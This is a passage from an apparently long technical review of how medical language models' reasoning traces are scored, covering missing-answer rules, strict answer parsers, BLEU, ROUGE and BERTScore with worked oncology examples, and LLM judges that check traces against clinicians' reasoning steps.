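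The prompt format alone also can't explain OpenBioLLM's failures in OncoReason. The model gave a forecast for every patient when answering directly, but gave no usable forecast for 37% of them when it also had to write a trace. The forecast comes last, so a long trace could have reached a length limit first, but this seems less likely because OpenBioLLM-8B wrote unusually little in Xu and colleagues' study. It may instead have stopped after the reasoning, or given a forecast without the required tags.

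Reading a sample of the 1,854 failed outputs would probably show why they failed. Text that breaks off mid-sentence would indicate truncation, and a clear forecast in the wrong place would indicate strict parsing. Hemadri and colleagues print none of these outputs. They report that ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions such as looking something up, did not solve the problem. That is not surprising if the models had trouble following instructions, because ReAct adds more of them.

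Strict parsing has caused failures elsewhere. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) asked for only a single letter, but Llama-2-70B-chat, a general-purpose model, sometimes replied with a sentence naming membranous nephropathy, a kidney disease, as the most likely diagnosis. A doctor could easily understand that answer, but software that searches for a letter could fail to parse it. Worked examples didn't help here, and the share of non-responses rose from 5.9% without them to 13.1% with several.

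The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to find the answers in such replies. This recovers usable answers, but they also gave GPT-3.5 the correct option, which may have made it more likely to mark vague replies as correct. It would be safer to give the extractor only the options and the reply.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that BioMistral's developers avoided the problem by restricting the model's output to the answer letters. This makes every answer readable, but the score doesn't measure whether the model would give a readable answer on its own, and the model can't write a reasoning trace.

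### How missing answers change a score

Researchers have to decide how to score a model on patients for whom it gives no answer. Let p be the share of missing answers and a the accuracy on the rest. Dropping the missing answers gives a score of a. Counting them as errors gives (1 − p) · a. Replacing each with a random choice between two labels gives (1 − p) · a + p/2 on average.

Hemadri and colleagues don't say which they did, but they probably dropped the missing patients or gave them some default label. They report a recall of 0.61 for OpenBioLLM with traces. If this is an average over the two labels, weighted by the number of patients with each, it equals the share of patients classified correctly. In that case, if they had counted missing predictions as errors, OpenBioLLM would have needed to be right for 97% of the patients it answered for, which is not believable for a model that scored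 0.61 when answering directly.

The table below assumes that they dropped them and shows what the other two choices would have done.

| Model | Direct answer | With trace, missing dropped | With trace, missing counted as errors | With trace, missing guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 53% | 52% | 32% | 51% |
| OpenBioLLM | 61% | 61% | 38% | 57% |
| Med42 | 63% | 66% | 65% | 66% |

Asking OpenBioLLM for a trace either makes no difference or lowers its score by 23 percentage points, depending on the rule for counting missing answers. Med42 improves slightly under every rule because it has few missing answers. Missing answers also affect the errors in months, because a missing forecast can't be compared with the patient's survival. Unless Hemadri and colleagues filled in values for the missing forecasts, OpenBioLLM's average errors with and without traces describe different groups of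 patients.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Dropping missing answers can make a model look better than it is if it tends to fail on difficult patients. Counting them as errors treats a missing forecast as equal to a wrong one, though a doctor can see that a forecast is missing and ask again. It would be best to report the share of missing answers separately and compare the two prompts on patients for whom the model answered under both. Missing answers also affect analyses of the traces themselves. When Wu, Xie and colleagues studied whether traces mention the facts in the record, they included only models with valid responses in more than 90% of cases, so we can learn little from their findings about the models that fail most often.

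The parser's strictness can also change which model seems better. *MeditronFO* (2026), which fine-tuned several open models on medical data, first accepted only an option letter after the word "Answer" and counted everything else as wrong. It then tried a lenient method that also accepted answers such as a letter in bold or the text of an option near the end of the reply.

| Starting model | Gain from medical training, strict parser | Gain, lenient parser |
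|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.92 points | +1.66 points |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.15 points | +1.70 points |

The strict parser could not read 6.4% of OLMo's answers before medical training. The lenient parser raised OLMo's score by at least 3.26 points, so about half of those answers must have been right, which is close to its accuracy on the readable answers. Most of the apparent gain in medical skill therefore came from writing answers where the strict parser could find them. Medical training made more of EuroLLM's answers unreadable, which hid a small improvement.

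### Newer medical models

Results from newer models suggest that medical training does not have to cause these failures. In *MeditronFO*, medical training reduced the share of unreadable answers for four of the five fully open models, and Gemma-3-27B's share stayed at or below 0.1%. On BRIDGE, MedGemma-27B scored 40.8 with direct answering and the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B scored 39.9, though the difference could be due to chance.

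Training a medical model to reason also seems to prevent very short traces. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which learned from medical reasoning examples, wrote much longer traces than most of the models in Xu and colleagues' study, but its accuracy was 55%, compared with 66% for the older Med42-8B. It also still depended heavily on being shown how to handle clinical text. When Wu, Gu and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and several other medical models of about its size improved by between 53.5% and 70.9% on BRIDGE.

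## BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as scores for rationales

Having clinicians read thousands of traces is slow and expensive, so many studies use an overlap metric, an automatic score for how closely a trace matches a reference rationale in wording or meaning. The most common are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Researchers developed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, and first tested BERTScore on translations and image captions. Two good translations of a sentence should say much the same thing, but two oncologists can give different good reasons for the same forecast.

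### Counting shared words

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the candidate text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can count as a match only once, so repeating a phrase earns nothing extra. The usual version, BLEU-4, multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

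BLEU = BP · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a model could score well by writing only a few safe words. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference for Mrs Lind reads "multiple metastases suggest a poor prognosis", and a model writes "multiple metastases do not suggest a poor prognosis".

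| n | n-grams in the candidate | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The candidate is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.41, which gives a BLEU of 41 out of 100.

ROUGE gives more weight to recall. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) defined ROUGE-N as the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. Many later papers, such as *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), combine this recall with precision in an F1 score.

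ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Lin shows why word order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one two-word sequence with the reference, "the gunman". The second candidate reverses who killed whom, and its ROUGE-L score is 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the first.

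In Mrs Lind's case, the negated sentence contains all six words of the reference in the same order. Recall is 6/6, precision is 6/8, and ROUGE-L is 0.86. The summarisation contests for which Lin reports results counted only recall, and the negated sentence would get a perfect score under that rule.

Suppose another model writes "widespread disease means survival is likely short". An oncologist would take this to mean nearly the same as the reference, but the two sentences share no words.

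| Candidate | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple metastases do not suggest a poor prognosis | 0.86 | 41 |
| Widespread disease means survival is likely short | 0 | 0 |

Both metrics therefore score a contradiction far higher than a paraphrase. *AgentsEval* (2026) makes the same criticisms in general terms: BLEU is too sensitive to paraphrase, and ROUGE-L overlooks factual mismatches. A single short example sentence exaggerates the problem, though, because two full traces about the same patient will usually share drug names, tumour sites and stock phrases even if they are worded differently, and few traces contradict the reference at every step. An average score over thousands of traces could still carry some information about quality, but experiments are needed to check whether it does.

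### Matching by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact word matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The metric pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. If x_i are the vectors for the reference and y_j those for the candidate, all scaled to length 1, then:

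R = (1/|x|) · Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

P = (1/|y|) · Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j)

BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. The product x_i · y_j is the cosine similarity of two tokens, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way.

This largely solves the paraphrase problem. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores the wrong sentence, "people like visiting places abroad", above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence shares two words with the reference. BERTScore can give credit for the similarity between "imported" and "foreign" and, in Mrs Lind's case, between "survival is likely short" and "poor prognosis".

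BERTScore probably helps much less with the negation. Every word of the reference appears in "multiple metastases do not suggest a poor prognosis", so recall should stay high, although "not" will shift the vectors of nearby words. Only "do" and "not" have no match in the reference, which lowers precision somewhat. The contradiction could easily still score higher than the paraphrase.

An optional weighting might make this worse. It multiplies each token's similarity by the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain the token, so rare words count for more. A word found in half the references gets a weight of 0.69, and one found in 1% of them gets 4.6. "Not" is a common word, so it would count for little even though it reverses the meaning.

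Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a collection of deliberately misleading paraphrase pairs, and found it more robust than earlier metrics. It is therefore somewhat sensitive to small changes that alter meaning. But PAWS is not a medical test, and one wrong number or misplaced "no" can make a clinical trace wrong.

Raw BERTScores also fall within a narrow range, which makes them hard to read. To spread them out, the paper proposes a baseline b, the average score for a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences:

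rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.83, for example, a raw score of 0.915 becomes 0.50 and a raw score of 0.78 becomes −0.29. A rescaled score of zero means two texts are no more alike than random sentences, and a negative score means they are less alike. Rescaling does not change the ranking of the models.

Rescaling BERTScores changes how large the differences between them look, so readers need to know whether a study did it. *MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark on correcting errors in clinical notes, names the language model used to compute its BERTScores and states that they were not rescaled.

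The choice between raw and rescaled scores can also affect a ranking when BERTScore is only one part of the total. *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition in which models put the stages of a clinical procedure in order and explain the order. The ordering is worth 80% of the official score, and BERTScore against an expert-verified rationale is worth 20%. If the organisers used raw scores, and the entrants' scores ran from 0.85 to 0.92, the best rationale would have earned only 1.4 points out of 100 more than the worst, which would have given teams little reason to improve their explanations.

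### OncoReason's scores

In OncoReason, Hemadri and colleagues used all three metrics to compare models' traces with DeepSeek-R1's traces, which they call "ground truth annotations". Based on these scores, they credit GRPO with "state-of-the-art interpretability" in the abstract.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 10.28 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.082 | −0.306 |
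| OpenBio | 13.08 | 0.311 | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.120 |
| Med42 | 57.95 | 0.447 | 0.150 | 0.241 | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.44 | 0.381 | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.038 |
| Med42, fine-tuned | 95.88 | 0.645 | 0.304 | 0.363 | 0.438 |
| Med42, fine-tuned, then GRPO | 98.00 | 0.652 | 0.308 | 0.368 | 0.442 |
| LLaMa3, fine-tuned | 97.41 | 0.644 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.438 |
| LLaMa3, fine-tuned, then GRPO | 98.15 | 0.653 | 0.310 | 0.370 | 0.443 |

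Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces produced nearly all the improvement. It raised Med42's BERTScore from 0.240 to 0.438, and GRPO added only 0.004. This is unsurprising because fine-tuning directly trains the models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's wording. The scores show that the models learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, but not that doctors can interpret what they write.

Meditron's negative BERTScore almost certainly means that Hemadri and colleagues rescaled their scores, though they don't say so. It also means that Meditron's traces resembled the references less than random sentences resemble each other, which is odd for two texts about the same cancer patient. Many of its outputs were probably not ordinary reasoning, since 1,911 of them contained no prediction. Hemadri and colleagues don't say whether the average includes those outputs. *MedRECT* is explicit about how it handles a similar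 problem, giving a similarity score of zero whenever a model misses an error it should have corrected.

More seriously, a standard BLEU of 98.15 is impossible with one reference per patient, given the other scores in the same row.

A BLEU of 0.9815 sets a minimum for the brevity penalty and for each of the four precisions, because none of them can be greater than 1. The brevity penalty must be at least 0.9815, so the traces are at least 98% as long as the references. The product of the four precisions must be at least 0.9815^4, or 0.928, so each precision must be at least 0.928 too. The traces also can't be much longer than the references, because the extra words would have nothing to match. If 93% of the two-word runs in a trace match a reference of nearly the same length, ROUGE-2 must be above 0.9, but the table gives 0.310.

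One can also work in the other direction. At equal lengths, a ROUGE-1 of 0.653 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.310 imply that p_1 is about 0.65 and p_2 about 0.31. Matches of three or four words can hardly be more common than matches of two, so the highest plausible BLEU is:

(0.65 × 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31)^(1/4) ≈ 0.37

The true figure is probably well below 37, since longer matches are usually rarer. BLEU pools its counts over all patients while ROUGE is usually an average of separate scores, but that can't explain a gap of 60 points. For comparison, *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) reports a best BLEU-4 of 14.3 for chest X-ray reports on the larger of its two datasets, and those reports are much more formulaic than an argument about survival.

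The column could have gone wrong in at least two ways. BLEU allows several references for each text and counts an n-gram as matched if any of them contains it. If the software compared every trace with the references for all the patients at once, nearly every phrase from a fine-tuned model would match. Alternatively, the column may contain only the brevity penalty, which some BLEU software prints next to the score. This would be close to 100 for models that had learned the usual length of a reference, and low for a model such as OpenBioLLM, which wrote very short traces in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Hemadri and colleagues have released their code, which could be used to check these explanations.

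### The teacher's own score

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the references, yet its BLEU score against them is only 31.44. The untrained Med42 also beats DeepSeek-R1 on every other metric in the table, so the faulty column doesn't fully explain DeepSeek-R1's poor results. DeepSeek-R1's BERTScore of 0.038 is barely above the score for random sentences.

If resemblance to these references measured the quality of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote them, should have scored near the top. A model that explains the same case twice will use different words the second time, and DeepSeek-R1 also had each patient's outcome when it wrote the references but presumably not when it was tested.

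The format of the answers may also have differed. The table of survival predictions has only direct-answering results for DeepSeek-R1, but according to the caption of the text-similarity table, every model in it used chain-of-thought prompting. If DeepSeek-R1 gave short answers, the metrics compared a few lines with a full trace, and its low score is very little evidence about its reasoning. Either way, the scores don't show that Med42 reasons better about cancer than DeepSeek-R1 does.

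### BLEU and accuracy across a few models

Hemadri and colleagues also plot BLEU against macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "living" and "deceased". They find a clear positive correlation, which they describe as "linking interpretability to predictive accuracy". The correlation is about 0.99 across the seven models that have an F1 score with traces.

But four of the seven are the fine-tuned models, which learned both the outcomes and DeepSeek-R1's style from the same training examples. They score high on both BLEU and F1. The other three had neither kind of training, and two of them often failed to give a prediction. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between these groups, so it would probably appear even if no model's forecast depended on its trace. Among the four fine-tuned models, F1 ranges only from 0.81 to 0.84, which is too narrow to show whether it rises with BLEU.

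Another result in the paper counts against the claimed link. LLaMa3 reached an F1 of 0.77 when it was trained only on the outcomes and wrote no reasoning, compared with 0.63 for the original Med42 with traces.

Correlations across only a few systems are unreliable. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of five systems that translated Turkish into English. The correlation was 0.05 for the recall version, 0.50 for the F1 version, and 0.83 for F1 with extra weight on rare words. For German into English, with 16 systems, the correlation was above 0.99 for all versions.

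A better test would compare patients using a single model. If LLaMa3's forecasts were right more often when its traces were closer to the references, differences in training between models couldn't explain the pattern. But a correct forecast could itself raise the score. DeepSeek-R1's reference trace for a patient who died probably includes phrases such as "poor prognosis" and "aggressive disease", and a LLaMa3 trace that leads to a forecast of death is likely to use them too. Researchers would need to remove the conclusions from both texts before scoring them, or have someone write the references without knowing the outcome.

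### Relevance and coherence

Hemadri and colleagues checked the training traces automatically, without reference texts. They measured each step's similarity to the patient's summary, which they call "relevance" (0.537 on average), and to neighbouring steps, which they call "coherence" (0.463). They also measured similarity to the instructions, which averaged 0.306, and took the low figure as a sign that the traces were specific to each patient.

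These averages have no baseline. Scoring each lung cancer trace for relevance against a different lung cancer patient's summary would provide one. If these mismatched pairs scored 0.50, most of the 0.537 would come from the shared subject of lung cancer, and little from the facts of the case. The paper also presents differences between cancers as meaningful. Relevance was highest for pancreatic cancer (0.567) and lowest for breast and colorectal cancer (0.525), but that gap is smaller than the standard deviation between individual traces (0.048). With thousands of patients, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may arise because pancreatic summaries use a narrower vocabulary.

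A higher coherence score isn't always better either. A trace that repeated one sentence six times would get a perfect 1. Two steps that drew opposite conclusions from the same course of nivolumab would probably score well because they share a topic. A sensible move from tumour sites to smoking history might score poorly. None of the scores measures whether a step is true, whether the conclusion follows from the steps, or whether a model's forecast depends on any of them.

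The scores might be more useful for finding traces that need human review. The relevance score of the least relevant step in a trace averaged 0.394, but in one trace it was 0.008. That step may be a harmless general remark or a sentence about an unrelated subject, and a doctor could tell which in a minute.

### Comparisons with human rankings

Several studies have checked overlap metrics against human judgements, with mixed results. An early one, *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), presents MMedBench, a set of 53,566 medical exam questions in six languages. GPT-4 wrote the reference rationales, and people verified 1,136 of them for testing.

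Qiu and colleagues asked five postgraduate medical students to rank the rationales of six models by accuracy, reasoning and knowledge, for 50 questions in each language, and compared these rankings with the automatic scores using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. BERTScore had the highest τ of the overlap metrics, at 0.538, while GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, had a τ of 0.660. If there were no ties, BERTScore agreed with the students on about 77% of pairs and GPT-4 on about 83%. Qiu and colleagues recommended BERTScore for testing new models because GPT-4's rankings were relative and hard to extend.

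This is evidence in favour of BERTScore, since random guessing would agree with the students on half the pairs. But the students could see the reference rationales, which probably led them to rank similar texts higher. They were also judging accuracy, and a rationale for the wrong option will differ from a reference that supports the right one. Length may have contributed too. GPT-3.5 received a low average rating of 2.37 on a scale from 1 to 6, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the students disliked its short replies. Short replies also score badly on BLEU, so BLEU scores and the students' ratings may sometimes have agreed because of length rather than the quality of the reasoning.

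The same study provides a counterexample to OncoReason's link between overlap and accuracy. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had no training on MMedBench, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly and scored 7.28 on BLEU-1, which counts only single words. BLOOMZ, after full fine-tuning on the benchmark, answered 45.1% correctly but scored 43.22. Fine-tuning had trained BLOOMZ to write rationales that resemble the references, and this raised its BLEU-1 score far more than answering correctly would have.

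More recent comparisons also vary. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) examined reports on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan common in dentistry. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with clinicians' preference rankings at a strength of 0.53 to 0.56. The correlations were somewhat weaker for factual consistency (0.43 to 0.45) and medical safety (0.45 to 0.48). The study concludes that the metrics are useful for quick, large-scale comparison but can't replace expert scoring of safety and correctness. That seems fair, since a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the clinicians' rankings. Zhou and colleagues evaluated actual reasoning, on difficult medical questions, and found correlations with expert scores of only −0.17 to 0.45.

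### BLEU as a stand-in for a clinical score

The most favourable recent evidence for BLEU comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained a model to write chest X-ray reports using a form of GRPO with BLEU-4 as the reward. They checked whether this pushed the model in a clinically sensible direction.

Guo and colleagues used CheXpert F1 as their clinical measure. CheXpert is software that reads a report and marks which of 14 categories, such as pneumonia or fracture, the report describes as present. The F1 score compares the marks for the model's report with those for the radiologist's. The model wrote four reports for each of 2,130 validation cases, and they calculated each report's advantage under both scores. If the two advantages have the same sign, both scores would push training in the same direction.

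| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages have the same sign | 75.6% | 80.5% |
| Both scores pick the same best report | 61.9% | 78.2% |

Random choice would pick the same best report only 25% of the time, so BLEU-4 carries clinical information here. Training on BLEU-4 also raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506, although the reward did not include CheXpert F1.

Rewards that looked more clinical did worse. When Guo and colleagues used CheXpert F1 as the reward, its scores varied so much within each group of reports that training collapsed. They also tried RadGraph F1, which compares the medical entities and relations in two reports, but CheXpert F1 then reached only 0.480. In one example, a garbled report beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" had a RadGraph F1 of 0.750, while a readable and correct report had 0.500. BLEU ranked them correctly, at 0.029 and 0.167,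 because it depends on matching runs of words, and the garbled report shared few with the reference.

The increase in agreement after training is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues believe that good wording and correct diagnosis became more closely connected, but part of the increase could come from tied scores. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs more alike. If several of the four reports were identical, they would tie on both scores. The published formulas have no rule for ties, and a program that takes the first tied report would record an agreement.

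With 75.6% agreement, BLEU-4 still disagreed with CheXpert F1 on about one report in four. This may not matter much in training, where errors in different directions can cancel out over thousands of updates, but it matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to know whether one patient's trace is sound. The correlations in other studies have the same limitation, because a metric can rank models correctly on average and still be a poor guide to any single text.

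X-ray reports are also easier to score against a reference than rationales are. A radiologist who looked at the same image wrote the reference, and both texts list what is visible, often in stock phrases such as "no pleural effusion". A forecast of Mrs Lind's survival can rest on her brain metastases, her failed chemotherapy or her general condition, and a good trace might emphasise any of them. So we can't assume that the agreement Guo and colleagues found holds for OncoReason, whose references came from a model that knew the outcomes.

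Some newer studies keep the overlap metrics and add a check on facts. *ViBMR* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese brain MRI reports, still reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, but also extracts labels from both texts for the region of the brain, the side, the abnormality, the severity of certain changes, and statements that nothing is abnormal. If TP is the number of labels that the two texts share, FP the number only in the model's report, and FN the number only in the reference, the score for one report is:

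F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a 20-word reference describes a lesion in the left frontal lobe, and the model's report is identical except for "right" instead of "left". ROUGE-L is 0.95. With one label each for region, side and abnormality, two labels match and one differs, so the label score is 4/6, or 0.67.

A similar check on OncoReason's traces could have caught the claim that a patient had no radiation when her summary listed it. It would be harder to apply to the sentence about Mrs Lind's prognosis. Software could extract the label "Metastases: present" from both the reference and the version with "do not suggest", so the two would match. The error is in the inference from the metastases to the prognosis, and the labels would have to cover inferences as well as findings to catch it.

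## Scoring step by step against reasoning written by clinicians

Labels for findings can't catch a bad inference, but a reader with an expert's argument to hand might. Several studies turn this kind of comparison into a score. A clinician's reasoning about a case becomes a list of steps, and a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's text) decides whether the trace contains each one. The score is the share of steps found:

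score = expert steps found in the trace / all expert steps

Suppose Mrs Lind suddenly becomes short of breath. The correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, and an expert writes five steps:

1. Breathlessness that starts suddenly suggests a new event rather than slow growth of the tumour.
2. Cancer makes blood clots more likely.
3. Her left calf is swollen, so a clot may have formed in her leg and travelled to her lungs.
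4. Her chest X-ray shows no pneumonia or collapsed lung.
5. Her heart tracing and blood tests show no sign of a heart attack.

One model's trace includes the sudden start and the link between cancer and clots. It then cites an ultrasound scan showing the right side of her heart straining while the left side pumps normally, as evidence that something is blocking blood flow into her lungs. It ends with a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. A cardiologist could well accept this argument, but it contains only steps 1 and 2, so it scores 2/5, or 0.40. If the expert had combined steps 4 and 5 into one step about ruling out other causes, the same text would have scored 0.50.

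Another model goes through all five steps, but it adds a long flight that Mrs Lind never took and wrongly diagnoses a panic attack. It still scores 1.0, because neither error affects the score.

### MedThink-Bench

The exam question about a stroke patient who catches pneumonia in hospital comes from MedThink-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues built to test this kind of scoring. Its 500 questions come from ten public datasets and cover ten domains, including diagnosis, treatment, pharmacology and prognosis. Two physicians independently worked out the reasoning for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Llama-3.3-70B's trace for the stroke patient contained two of the three expert steps, so it scored 0.67 despite its wrong answer.

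Their judge, LLM-w-Rationale, receives the question, the whole trace and one expert step at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the trace supports that step. A model can therefore take the steps in a different order or combine several in one sentence without losing marks. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also ran a judge without giving it the expert's steps. It had to determine how many steps a question needed and how many of them the trace contained. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

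Twelve models answered the questions with chain-of-thought prompting, and medical experts scored the same traces.

| Automatic score | Correlation with expert scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of models (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Five text-similarity metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

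Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.88 means that the judge with expert steps ordered only four pairs differently from the experts. The judge without those steps ordered 31 differently, which is little better than chance. It also gave every model a high score, between 0.823 and 0.907, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. A judge without a list of necessary steps may treat the steps in the trace as the necessary ones, and therefore score the trace as complete.

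Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' task in two ways, which affects how much the high correlation proves. In one passage, the experts decided for themselves which steps a question needed and counted how many the trace contained. That would mean the judge matched a fairly independent assessment. In another, they checked the trace for the steps already written for the benchmark. The experts and the judge would then have done the same narrow task, and the result would mainly show that GPT-4o-mini can recognise a given step in a text.

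The judge is much less reliable on a single trace than on an average over many. The experts did not credit about 15% of the steps that the judge credited, and the judge missed about 16% of the steps that the experts credited. Over 500 questions these errors nearly cancel out, so MedGemma-27B scored 0.769 with the judge and 0.759 with the experts. In one case, the judge credited Qwen3-32B for an idea that the model had considered and later rejected. Models trained to reason often write down ideas and then drop them, so this error could be common.

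The choice of judge made little difference among capable models. Seven of them gave Llama-3.3-70B's traces average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, and scores ranged from 0.538 to 0.567 across five wordings of the judge's prompt. But three small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, gave the same traces 0.704 to 0.891, evidently because they answered yes too readily. A good judge also saves time. The experts needed about 62 hours, while GPT-4o-mini needed 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents.

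### Good traces with wrong answers

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues list the judge's top three as MedGemma-27B at 0.769, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B at 0.737 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.727. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B did best on prognosis. Med42-70B came last overall, at 0.482.

Yet MedGemma answered 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3, whose traces scored lower, answered 69.2% correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to reasoning. They may be right, but their scoring methods could explain at least part of the mismatch. OpenAI's interface hides o3's full reasoning, so the researchers presumably scored only the explanation in its reply, which could omit steps o3 took. They also extracted answers with fixed text patterns and required an exact match, so the software may have misread some of MedGemma's answers.

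Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B significantly outperformed DeepSeek-R1, but this can't be right as stated, because DeepSeek-R1 is in the top three of the ranking and Qwen3-32B is not. The claim would fit the scores from the judge without expert steps, which put Qwen3-32B first.

Because the questions were already public, some models may have been trained on them. Zhou and colleagues estimated that this contamination affected 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma, 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, and at most 7.6% for the other models they could test. On 200 questions with no sign of contamination, the accuracy of MedGemma and Llama-3.3-70B fell noticeably. Step scores hardly changed for any model, which makes sense because the experts wrote their steps specifically for the benchmark, so the models can't have memorised them.

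### Reasons taken from published cases

To build MedCaseReasoning from published case reports, Wu and colleagues kept only the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", since a differential diagnosis is the list of illnesses a doctor considers. OpenAI's o4-mini then split each report into a presentation that stops before the diagnosis becomes obvious, a numbered list of the doctors' reasons, and the final diagnosis. The researchers used o4-mini's ratings to drop reports that were thin or considered fewer than two alternatives. They also removed cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged because they did not match the original article or seemed implausible, leaving 14,489. The test set has 897 cases with especially clear reasoning.

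The four physicians who checked 100 cases found no invented details in 98% of them. The reasons were faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%, and the diagnosis was faithful and reasonable to infer in 92%. In the other 8%, a good doctor may not be able to reach the diagnosis from the text.

Wu and colleagues measure reasoning recall, the share of published reasons that the trace contains, averaged over all cases, with o4-mini as the judge. They also fine-tuned three small models on the published reasons. Each model first rewrote the lists of reasons as continuous text for its own training, so that a stronger model could not add extra knowledge.

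| Model | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in ten tries | Reasoning recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.0% | 64.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| MedReason-8B, fine-tuned | 30.3% | 50.1% | 52.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 27.8% | 47.9% | 48.5% |
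| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.4% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 24.9% | 42.5% | 48.6% |

Training clearly improved the diagnoses, including on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that were not in the training data. On those cases, Qwen's ten-try accuracy rose from 12.3% to 25.2%. The abstract gives average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall, but the table gives 41% for ten-try accuracy and 29% for recall. LLaMA's ten-try accuracy rose by almost 15 points, but its recall rose by only 3.4 points, which could be chance.

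The way Wu and colleagues chose traces probably inflates the correlation of 0.71 between recall and accuracy. Each model answered every case ten times, and they scored a trace from a correct answer if there was one. A more accurate model therefore has more scored traces that led to the right diagnosis, and those traces presumably contain more of the right reasons. This could also account for some of the gain from training, even if the reasoning in a typical attempt had not improved.

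Recall also correlated with trace length, at 0.79, which is unsurprising because extra statements don't lower recall. Both correlations are based on only about eight models.

A trace can get full marks despite a reasoning error, as in the printed example of the patient with Wilson disease who became psychotic after a liver transplant. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave one of the three published reasons and the wrong diagnosis. After fine-tuning, it gave all three reasons, scoring 3/3, and correctly diagnosed schizophrenia. But the new trace also used a low level of the anti-rejection drug to rule out liver rejection due to missed medication. That is backwards, because missed doses would lower the level.

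To check the judge, one physician reviewed 89 of its decisions and accepted 84, or 94%. This is encouraging, although someone who sees a decision before assessing it may be inclined to agree. Recall depends on how lenient the judge's criteria are. In *MedGuideX* (2026), which uses the same test cases, the judge also credits reasons that a trace covers only implicitly, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable.

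Newer models still leave out a lot. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) used a similar measure, fact recall, on 114 oncology cases. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting averaged 0.617, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.528, and the small model Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.405.

### Factual errors and decisive steps

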